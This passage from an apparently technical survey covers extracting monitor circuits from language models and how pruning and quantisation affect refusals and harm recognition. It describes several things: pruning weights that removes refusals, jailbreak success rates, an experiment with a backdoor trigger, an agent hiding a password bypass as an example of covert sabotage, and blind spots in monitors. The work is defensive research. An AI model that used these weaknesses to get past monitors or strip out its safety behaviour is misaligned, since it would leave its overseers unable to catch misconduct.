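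The 571 neurons cannot run alone as a network, because the model has to run the first nine layers in full to compute a neuron in layer 10. In practice, SIREN is a probe that reads many layers at once. It makes the classifier smaller but does not reduce the computation that produces its input.

### Finding the weights behind a behaviour

SIREN picks neurons that carry information about harm, whether or not the model acts on that information. Other researchers look for the weights that cause a behaviour, usually by estimating what would happen if they set each weight to zero:

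change in loss ≈ −weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to a given response. If a weight is 0.2 and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.5, setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, so the weight was making the response more likely.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used scores of this kind to look for the weights behind refusals in Llama-2-chat. To refuse to help with fraud, a model must understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a suitable reply, and ordinary tasks also require much of this. The researchers therefore ranked the weights separately on refusals and on ordinary instructions, and selected the roughly 3% that mattered for the first but not the second.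 Removing these weights badly weakened the model's refusals but only mildly affected its general ability.

This subtraction is a poor way to build a monitor because it discards the parts of the model needed to understand language. Refusal might be most vulnerable in the remaining 3%, but that part cannot process a transcript on its own.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, applied a similar method to the opposite behaviour, complying with harmful requests. Removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used jailbreaks. The models kept most of their general ability, but they became more cautious and followed instructions somewhat less well.

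Weights found using one kind of harmful content, such as malware, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. The method did not find a similarly compact set of weights for factual knowledge, so it does not find one for every ability. The weights for harmful content were more clearly separate after safety training than before it, so a mask found at one stage of training may not work at the next.

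Orgad and colleagues also compared four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing requests for it, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harmful requests. The four depended on largely different weights. After the researchers removed the weights for producing harmful content, the models could still do the other three. Someone extracting a monitor should therefore look for the weights that support detection, because the weights that support refusal may be mostly different.

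Another experiment examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The misalignment also depended on a small set of weights, but removing the weights tied to harmful answers did not prevent it. A monitor built around one kind of misbehaviour may therefore be of little use for detecting another.

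### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers judge whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour by testing whether it is sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when they neutralise the rest of the model, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they neutralise only the circuit.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measure both with a task score, Q, which is the model's average preference for right answers over wrong ones:

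sufficiency = Q(circuit alone) / Q(whole model)

necessity = Q(whole model) − Q(whole model without the circuit)

If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3 and the model without the circuit scores 0.5, the sufficiency is 3/4 = 0.75 and the necessity is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. "Neutralising" a part can mean setting its output to zero or fixing it at its average value, and the choice can change the result. The average is often better because other parts of the network may depend on that normal level.

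A circuit can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, and vice versa. If a model has two separate routes to a refusal, either may be sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works. Conversely, removing the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified disrupts harmful answers, but a model reduced to those weights produces nothing usable.

A monitor that runs by itself must be sufficient for detecting misconduct. Necessity also matters if an auditor wants the monitor's verdict to explain the full model's behaviour.

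### Learning which parts to keep

Importance scores rate each weight separately and can miss parts that matter only in combination. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, instead learn a whole mask at once. They give every attention head and every MLP neuron an adjustable number, z, and keep the unit if z is high enough:

mask = 1 if 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the z values to minimise

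difference between the circuit's output and the full model's + λ × number of units kept

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. The mask jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in z usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust z during training. Yu and colleagues solve this by running the model with the exact zeros and ones but calculating the adjustments as if the mask changed smoothly.

For refusals, they trained two masks together on 100 examples. One mask was trained to select a small circuit that refuses harmful requests, and the other to select a large remainder that keeps the model's general abilities but no longer refuses. A penalty discouraged overlap between the two. Training took about half an hour.

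In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit contained 0.32% of the attention heads and 1.38% of the neurons. Running alone, it gave no harmful answers to harmful requests in either of two test sets. The circuit in Qwen3-8B was larger, with 0.87% of the heads and 9.1% of the neurons, and it gave harmful answers to 2.3% and 7.8% of the requests in the two sets. In both cases, the rest of the model lost most of its refusals but kept most of its general ability.

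Yu and colleagues conclude that the small circuit is sufficient for safe behaviour, but their main results do not establish this because they cover only its responses to harmful requests. A circuit that refused everything or produced nonsense would also give no harmful answers. In a different test in the paper, the researchers left out their method for training the mask and also found an attack success rate of zero, but only because the model had collapsed and could no longer do arithmetic. To show that the circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, they would need to report how often it refuses harmless ones.

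The tests also concern different parts of the model. The part whose removal disabled Llama's refusals had 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, so it cannot be the circuit that ran alone. The tests therefore don't identify a single circuit that is both necessary and sufficient.

The paper's backdoor experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained models to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt began with a certain nonsense phrase, then extracted a circuit for this behaviour. It kept 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. Running alone, it refused every prompt that contained the phrase and almost none that didn't. The circuit could therefore detect that trigger, but extracting the circuit required examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has those could search for the phrase directly.

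### Models trained with few connections

A circuit cut from an ordinary model can be much smaller than the model but still too tangled to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new models in which most weights are zero, described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

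The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few neurons and channels as possible while reaching a set level of accuracy. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models (ordinary models, in which nearly all weights are nonzero) that predicted code equally well. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since removing them badly damaged performance.

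The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One early neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records which kind. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

Understanding a circuit in this detail can reveal how it will fail. One model determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list too early, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. If a monitor were this easy to understand, its operator could look for blind spots before an attacker found them.

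Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Even at 100 times, a sparse monitor that used as much computation as a dense model with a billion weights would be about as capable as a dense model with ten million. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models to match frontier models.

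They therefore tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention block and MLP block, a learned map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction. They trained the maps and the sparse model together. They also ran mixtures that switch from one model to the other partway through, and trained the sparse model so that these mixtures gave nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

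To test the connection between the sparse and dense models, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

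In principle, an operator could use these maps to follow a large model's reasoning through a readable companion model. The companion would cover only what it had learned to imitate, and it might not learn rare behaviour, which adds little to the average error that training minimises. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the companion to an important subject, such as deception or refusal, but they don't report building such a model.

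### Reading single weights and splitting dense ones

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether someone could understand a sparse model one weight at a time, without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They accepted a rule only if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and the places it excluded accounted for no more than 25%.

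About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70m. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights handled one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most refer to one token or its immediate neighbours, and are much simpler than a rule such as "the agent is hiding something from the user".

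Yan and colleagues avoid training a new sparse model. They take a weight matrix, W, from an existing dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, forms a unit that takes a few inputs and affects a few outputs. Researchers can keep or neutralise these units as they would neurons. The method matched trained alternatives in accuracy with less than 1% as much data, and its circuits usually had fewer connections.

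The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. After some further training, the resulting model predicted text about as well as a weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, but used 20.6 million tokens rather than the other model's 2.9 billion. They also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

Circuits from the weight-sparse model failed the necessity test on two of the four tasks, since removing them hardly hurt performance or even improved it. This shows that sparse training does not guarantee a circuit that the model depends on. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' findings, because Yan and colleagues trained this comparison model themselves and left out part of the original recipe. All four tasks were narrow, such as choosing the right pronoun or a year that comes after the one given.

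### Why copying a model's refusals is not enough

A refusal circuit indicates what the full model already treats as harmful. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 950 and complies with 50. A circuit that always agrees with the full model will flag the 950 and pass the 50. The operator can already see the 950 refusals in the model's output, so the circuit provides no new information.

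Imperfect copying lets the circuit catch very few of the model's mistakes. If the circuit disagrees with the full model on 20 of the 1,000 requests and the disagreements fall at random, about one will be a harmful request that the model accepted and the circuit flagged. The other 19 will be requests that the model refused and the circuit missed.

Covert misconduct is harder still to detect, because there may be no harmful request to recognise. A user might ask an agent to add a login page, and the agent might add a hidden way around the password without treating this as something to refuse. Refusal may also be spread across more of the model than one circuit contains.

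The developer can avoid some of this by training the mask on independent labels instead of the model's refusals. The classifiers from Sawtell and colleagues and from Jiao and colleagues use such labels, so their classifications can differ from those of the model they are built on. Orgad and colleagues also found that detection and refusal use largely different weights, which gives some hope that a model can detect a harmful request even when it complies. But an extracted monitor will have the same gaps in knowledge as the full model, and labelled examples of covert misconduct are scarce.

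Like a small model reading a larger one's text, a circuit that runs separately can use only what it computes itself, so it may miss a plan that depends on parts of the model the mask removed. Feeding it the full model's activations would solve this, but the large model would then have to be running, and the circuit would become a more elaborate probe.

The extracted copy can also go out of date. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had linked to refusals and found that further fine-tuning could still undo the model's safety training. The fine-tuning may have created new routes around the frozen weights, and a circuit extracted earlier would lack those routes.

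None of these studies shows an extracted subnetwork auditing its full model on open-ended behaviour, such as a long programming session in which nobody has specified the misconduct in advance. The closest results concern harmful text and a backdoor with a known trigger. As a useful first experiment, researchers could extract a monitor using independent labels and test it on sessions where the full model misbehaved without refusing or admitting it. They would also need to measure the monitor's false alarms on ordinary sessions and compare it with a probe trained on the same labels.

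## What do pruning and quantisation do to safety-relevant representations?

Compression can change how a model handles harmful requests even when its average quality barely changes. Most studies measure this by counting refusals, but a monitor needs to recognise harm, not to refuse requests. The few studies that measured both abilities found that a model can lose much of one and keep most of the other.

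### Why rare behaviour is vulnerable

Developers usually compress a model in ways that limit the damage to its performance on ordinary text. The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input on sample text, so a weight whose input is large but rarely active gets a low score. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input that is 20 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest. The input's typical size (the square root of its average square) is 0.63, so the weight scores 0.32. A weight of 0.4 on an input that is always 1 scores 0.4 and is removed later, although on the rare token the first weight contributes 10 and the second only 0.4. If the rare input signals a request for a weapon, removing the first weight could impair the model's handling of such requests while hardly affecting its average quality.

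The choice of sample text does seem to matter. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of two Llama chat models, then attacked them with adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a harmful request to prevent a refusal. The attacks worked 9% of the time on the full Llama-2-7B. After pruning, they worked 24% of the time when the sample text was ordinary instructions, but only 13% when it was harmful requests and refusals. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 1%, 13% and 4%. The test had only 100 harmful prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

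Quantisation rounds numbers rather than removing them. Three bits can represent eight values. Spread evenly from −1 to 1, those values are 0.29 apart, but if one outlier stretches the range to ±100, they are 29 apart and most differences between ordinary numbers are lost. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studied rounding in the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. It measured the error along the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At three bits, this error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, mainly because outliers in Qwen made the rounding coarser.

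Rounding is most likely to change decisions that were already close. *QuantiBias* (2026) treats the rounding error as random noise. If a model prefers the safe answer by a margin m, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

chance that the answer flips = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. A margin of 3σ gives a 0.1% chance of a flip, and a margin of 0.5σ gives 31%. Questions that a model answers confidently will rarely change, but it may start to comply with a request that it had only just refused.

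### Early evidence from pruned networks

According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruning affected some examples far more than others, and later that compression worsened the treatment of under-represented groups. In 2024, Hong and colleagues compared compressed language models on several aspects of trustworthiness and found that quantised models generally did better than pruned ones.

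In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested whether pruning destroys information that probes can find. They pruned three language models, including a version of BERT, and trained probes to identify parts of speech and sentence structure. Removing up to 60% of the weights barely affected performance on the models' main training task, and the probes' scores mostly fell only when that performance did. The loss was greater for rare words than for common ones.

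Nikoulina and colleagues also proved that the more closely a property is tied to the text, the more removing it from a model's representations harms the model's word predictions. Grammar affects almost every word, so a compressed model that predicts text well has probably kept it. Whether an agent is hiding something may affect very few words, so good text prediction is much weaker evidence that the model still represents it.

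### Refusals and incoherent replies

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an open model that answers questions about images. They tested it on 420 requests whose harmful part was in the text, the image or writing inside the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was a coherent refusal, a coherent harmful answer or incoherent.

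| Version | Coherent refusals | Incoherent replies | Harmful answers | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

When pruning increased from 30% to 50% of the weights, refusals fell by about 10 percentage points and incoherent replies rose by 18. Harmful answers also became less common, so the half-pruned model would have looked safest on a test that counted only harmful answers. The share of refusals among coherent replies fell more gradually, which suggests that much of the sharp drop in refusals came from general damage to the model. Quantisation to 4 bits damaged the model about as much as pruning 20% to 30% of the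 weights, although it cuts the storage needed for each weight by about three-quarters.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible for refusals. They copied activations from a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one, one component at a time. A component scored highly if swapping in its activations changed the model's preference between opening words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". When they pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-scoring components, the model refused 32.5% of requests, compared with an average of 32.6% when they pruned 30 random components. Pruning the 51 components outside the top 30 did more damage, lowering refusals to 27.7% and making 12.6% of replies incoherent, but it also removed more weights.

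A component can therefore influence refusals without being essential to them. However, pruning half of a component's weights is a fairly mild test, and deleting the 30 components entirely might have had a larger effect. The model was also a poor test case because it complied with most harmful requests even before compression.

### Fewer refusals at the same quality

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a developer could skip safety tests if a quantised model still wrote well. It compared 51 combinations of model and storage format across six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B compressed with GPTQ, a 4-bit method, refusals fell by 68 points while the main quality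 score rose by 8.

No quality measure was a consistent guide to safety. Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every pairing the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. The number of bits was also a poor guide. According to the language model that judged the replies, the 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ changed refusal rates by up to 51 and 57 points respectively, while Q4_K_M, which also uses roughly 4 bits, changed them by at most 2.7.

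Some of these figures depend on how researchers count refusals. For one version of Mistral-7B, a keyword search and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) describes a keyword search that labelled 37.5% of a model's replies to harmless prompts as refusals. Nearly all of those replies contained "I'm sorry", often because the prompt asked for a summary of a passage that the researchers had accidentally left out. After they fixed the prompts, the rate fell to 5%.

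*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) used human labels to correct its automatic counts and found that, across small models, 4-bit quantisation lowered refusals by 3.6 points and raised harmful compliance by 2.6. Collapses like the one in Llama-3.2-1B are therefore probably not typical. However, the correction relied on 100 labelled replies, and the two labellers agreed only moderately.

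Changes in the refusal direction do not explain which models stop refusing after quantisation. Kadadekar compared the direction before and after quantisation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantised model he examined, including those that had stopped refusing. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it would not show whether harmful requests still moved the activations far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal.

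Chhabra and Khalili likewise found that a single direction still controlled refusals after pruning or quantisation. The layer or token position where this direction worked best moved in most of the pruned models but in none of the quantised ones. They suggest this helps explain why pruning does more harm. But of the two pruned versions of Llama-3-8B, the one in which the position had not moved was more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes.

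Damage can also be gradual. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that people can try to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B at 6 bits, no features were destroyed, but 48.7% were blurred, meaning that they still rose and fell with the originals, though no longer closely enough to count as the same feature. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can miss this damage.

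### Answers that flip

An average can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 60 right answers become wrong and 50 wrong answers become right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, although 11% of the answers have changed between right and wrong.

Rath and Maliakkal cite two studies that found this pattern after quantisation. Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that 5% to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In 2026, Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantised models on questions about social groups, and up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident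 ones, as the noise model in *QuantiBias* would predict.

Rath and Maliakkal then ran a similar test on pruning. They asked three models 12,148 questions that the accompanying text did not contain enough information to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown". When they used Wanda to remove half of Mistral-7B's weights, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Random guessing would give a stereotyped answer a third of the time, so the model had not simply started guessing.

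Removing half the weights of the other two models, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, raised their perplexity by 47% and 28%, much larger increases than Mistral's, but hardly changed their shares of stereotyped answers. Perplexity therefore did not reveal the problem in Mistral, and it also gave the wrong ranking of how much pruning increased stereotyping in the three models.

After 70% pruning, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 48% and 59% of the questions that had never produced one before. This may overstate the harm, because the researchers asked each question five times and counted it if any answer was stereotyped. A model that guessed independently each time would meet that criterion for 87% of questions. The clearer finding is that the models became much less likely to say that they could not tell. Gemma chose "unknown" 93% of the time before pruning and 34% afterwards.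 A monitor with the same problem might give confident scores to sessions that it should pass to a stronger monitor.

### Pruning with safety in mind

Pruning can also reduce harmful output if the developer chooses the weights for that purpose. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collected a model's own safe and unsafe replies and scored each weight by

Wanda score on unsafe replies / Wanda score on safe replies

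They removed the highest-scoring weights from one component at a time, recalculating the scores as they went, and stopped once they had removed about 3% of all weights.

In Mistral-7B, unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, and the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 46–54% to 1–22%. But refusals of harmless requests also rose from 23% to 46%, and a general quality score fell from 8.1 to 7.1. When the researchers removed 3% of the weights evenly and in a single pass, 11.2% of replies to harmful requests were still unsafe and the quality score fell to 2.7.

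Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tried to preserve a model's refusals while reducing the compute needed to run it. Their method prunes differently for each batch of prompts. It processes a small sample of the input and compares its activations with stored examples from harmful and harmless prompts. If the input looks harmful, the method keeps the channels that harmful prompts usually activate most.

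After 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B refused 57% of test prompts with this protection, 38% when pruned by the same method without it, and 32% when pruned at random. The paper is inconsistent about how often the model wrongly accepted a prompt, giving 25% with protection and 31% without it in one place, and 22% and 35% in another, but the rate is lower with protection in both. The protection also depends on a small monitor, because a harmful prompt that the first check classifies as harmless is handled like any other prompt.

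These results are compatible with the damage that ordinary pruning does. Standard Wanda keeps the weights that contribute most to processing general text, which may exclude those behind rarely used safety behaviour. Si and colleagues removed weights that were unusually active in harmful replies, and Patel and colleagues kept channels that were active on harmful prompts. The measurements also differ, which matters because a model that refuses nearly half of all harmless requests looks very safe if researchers count only harmful answers. Neither study tested whether its pruned models had become more biased or less willing to admit uncertainty.

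### Refusing harm and recognising it

Si and colleagues found that their pruned model predicted the words of unsafe requests about as well as before, and concluded that it could still recognise such requests. But predicting the next word of a request rarely requires judging whether the request is harmful, so the result shows that the model could still follow the text, not that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

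Orgad and colleagues tested recognition more directly by asking models whether requests were harmful. The models largely kept this ability after the researchers removed the weights for producing harmful content, though the detailed results show some large exceptions. The researchers also report what happened when they removed the weights for refusing or detecting harm.

| Model | Ability whose weights they removed | Refuses harmful requests | Calls harmful requests harmful | Calls harmless requests harmful |
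|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 85% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Producing harmful content | 99% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusing | 11% | 99% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Producing harmful content | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusing | 19% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Detecting harm | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the refusal weights made both models worse at recognising harmful requests, but in opposite ways. Used as a monitor, the damaged Llama would flag 63% of harmless requests, while the damaged Qwen would miss 82% of harmful ones. These figures come from the broader of two methods for finding the weights. The narrower method removed far fewer weights and did less damage, but Llama would still flag 39% of harmless requests and Qwen would still miss 37% of harmful ones.

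The last row is the most worrying for anyone who checks a monitor by counting refusals. Qwen no longer classified any harmful request as harmful, but it still refused 81% of them. A refusal test would have shown only a modest decline, even though the model was useless as a monitor.

A model can also refuse to act as a monitor. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights Qwen uses to produce harmful content, it refused to answer 91% of questions about whether a request was harmful. They got the verdicts in the table by writing the start of each answer themselves. An operator would need to do something similar or read the model's activations instead.

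Orgad and colleagues chose the weights deliberately, so ordinary compression may not separate the abilities as sharply. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) compared recognition with behaviour after ordinary quantisation. They estimated which words a model was ready to output at each layer before it started to answer, and counted those related to danger, illegality or refusal. Their score is the AUROC for separating 313 dangerous prompts from 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words.

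Quantising to 8 bits changed the score by at most 0.011 in each of six models. At 4 bits, the score fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and changed by less than 0.01 in four others. The sixth, modified to stop it refusing, improved from a very low score. Qwen3-1.7B refused 40% of dangerous requests after 4-bit quantisation, up from 38%, so its refusal rate did not reveal that its internal recognition had weakened.

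Quantisation also made three of the Qwen models more likely to use words associated with compliance when a prompt was dangerous. Prosvirnin and colleagues consider this the main weakness of quantised models, but none of the three gave more harmful answers at 4 bits. The paper's recognition score uses a word list that includes refusal terms, so a model that recognised danger but did not tend to refuse could score too low.

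A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training shows why researchers need both measurements. It tended to tell users that their request was illegal and then suggest an alternative. A keyword search found no refusals, but the model's recognition score was 0.976, among the highest of the six models in the study.

### What this means for a compressed monitor

A developer who compresses a language model to use as a monitor can tolerate losing some refusals, as long as the model still recognises misconduct and gives a score. Refusing less might even help if the original model declined to read harmful transcripts. But the experiments on Llama and Qwen show that when compression damages refusal, it can also damage recognition.

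Model size may matter too. In Kadadekar's tests, the 4-bit methods cut refusals by 62 to 68 points in Llama-3.2-1B, 21 to 23 in the 3-billion-weight version and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B. Prosvirnin and colleagues found a clear loss of recognition only in their smallest model. These studies tested few models, which differ in more than size. But monitors are often small, so developers should not assume that results from larger models apply to them.

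Compression can also shift a monitor's scores so that its old threshold no longer works well, even if the scores still carry the information needed to detect problems. Sessions that scored close to the threshold are the most likely to be classified differently, and even a small shift can badly miscalibrate a monitor set to allow very few false alarms. Two versions of a monitor may therefore have almost the same AUROC but flag quite different sessions.

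If the developer compresses the monitored model and keeps an existing probe, the probe's coefficients may no longer match the activations. Duan found that quantisation rarely caused a large drop in a probe's AUROC, but he did not test pruning. Elluru and colleagues compared features in the image-processing part of LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after compression. Pruning kept more of the features than 4-bit quantisation, but turned them further from their original directions. Their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.47 after pruning and 0.73 after quantisation.

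A probe can still work after some rotation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on later versions of the models they were trained on. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. That experiment did not involve pruning, and 62 degrees is a much larger rotation. The developer can train a new probe to read the information unless pruning has removed it.

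The evidence on recognition also comes almost entirely from harmful requests, where the danger is usually visible in the prompt. None of these studies measured whether a compressed model still represents an agent's concealed sabotage or deception.

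## How can one check that safety-relevant representations are preserved?

After pruning or quantising a model, a developer can run the full and reduced versions on the same inputs and compare their verdicts and activations. Altering the activations and seeing whether the verdict changes gives the strongest evidence, because it tests whether the model still uses a representation. Popular similarity measures are unreliable because they can give a nearly perfect score to a model that has lost the one feature a monitor depends on.

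Klabunde (2025) distinguishes functional similarity, which mainly concerns two models' outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns their intermediate activations. A developer should check both, because two models can have similar activations but give different verdicts, or the reverse.

### Agreement case by case

The simplest test is to give both versions of the monitor the same labelled transcripts and compare their verdicts one by one, since many answers can change while the average stays similar. If the full monitor catches 270 of 300 bad cases and the pruned one catches 268, the pruned monitor may have lost 20 of the original catches and gained 18 others. If most of the 20 involve hidden backdoors, pruning may have removed something specific to detecting them. In the study of 50 quantised models that Rath and Maliakkal cite, the bias scores were nearly unchanged despite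 asymmetries of up to 18.6% between demographic groups.

The developer should calculate agreement between the full and pruned monitors separately for bad and harmless cases, because on ordinary traffic a monitor that never raised an alarm would agree about 99% of the time with one that flags 1% of sessions. It also helps to measure how often the full monitor gives different verdicts when it scores the same transcript twice. If it does so in 2% of cases, a 2% disagreement with the pruned version is not evidence of damage.

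High agreement between the full and pruned monitors means that pruning has barely changed the verdicts on cases like those in the test. Both monitors can still miss the same cases, and they can reach the same verdict for different reasons. For example, the full monitor might recognise a plan to steal data while the pruned one responds only to the word "password". The two would then agree on password theft but disagree when an agent stole other data.

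### Old and new probes

Probes can test for information that does not show up in the verdicts. Before compressing the model, the developer trains a probe on the full model's activations and sets some test examples aside. After compression, the developer runs those examples through the reduced model and applies the old probe unchanged. The developer then trains a new probe on the reduced model's activations, using the original training examples, and compares the two probes' results.

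| Old probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information survives in roughly the same coordinates |
| Fails | Works | The information survives in changed coordinates |
| Fails | Fails | The layer no longer carries the information in a form that a linear probe can use, or there are too few training examples |
| Works | Fails | Something went wrong in training the new probe |

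In Duan's tests of fine-tuned models, the old probes failed because the information had mostly moved, not disappeared. Independent fine-tuning runs degraded the old probes similarly, so a single faulty run did not cause the failures. Probes on the model's response lost at least about as much performance as probes on the prompt, which ruled out the choice of token as the cause.

The same approach can test many features at once. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder trained on an original model to a pruned version. The autoencoder performed about as well as one trained on the pruned version. This suggests that most features survived, though the overall score could be good even if one feature was lost.

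After a model is updated, an old probe may still rank cases well even if its old threshold no longer works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested unchanged probes on 16 updates of public language models, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in the main results. AUROC depends only on how scores rank, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false positive rate from 1% to about 15%.

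These updates were new versions of models rather than compressed copies, but Shire and Kim cite a compression study in which a harm probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after pruning. In all nine cases from the first phase of their own study, setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target without new labels.

### Is the probe doing the work itself?

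If a new probe works, the activations contain enough information to identify harmful requests, but the reduced model may not identify them itself. Activations carry information about the words in the prompt, and a powerful probe could learn to recognise harmful requests from those words. A linear probe is less able to do this, but with 4,096 coefficients it can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred training examples.

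A control task measures how much the probe can learn by itself. The developer gives each topic an arbitrary label, such as 1 for cooking and 0 for travel, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and tests it on new questions about the same topics. The model is unlikely to represent arbitrary labels, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which topic. Suppose the original probe is 95% accurate on harmfulness. If the control probe is only 60% accurate, the model probably represents harmfulness in a form that is easy to extract. If the control probe is 93% accurate, the original probe's accuracy is only weak evidence that the model does so.

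Another useful control is a classifier given only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared its probes with one on XSTest, a collection whose safe prompts were written to include alarming words. The probes beat the classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they were using more than vocabulary. The paper warns that the size of this advantage depends on the test set.

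### Recognition without a trained probe

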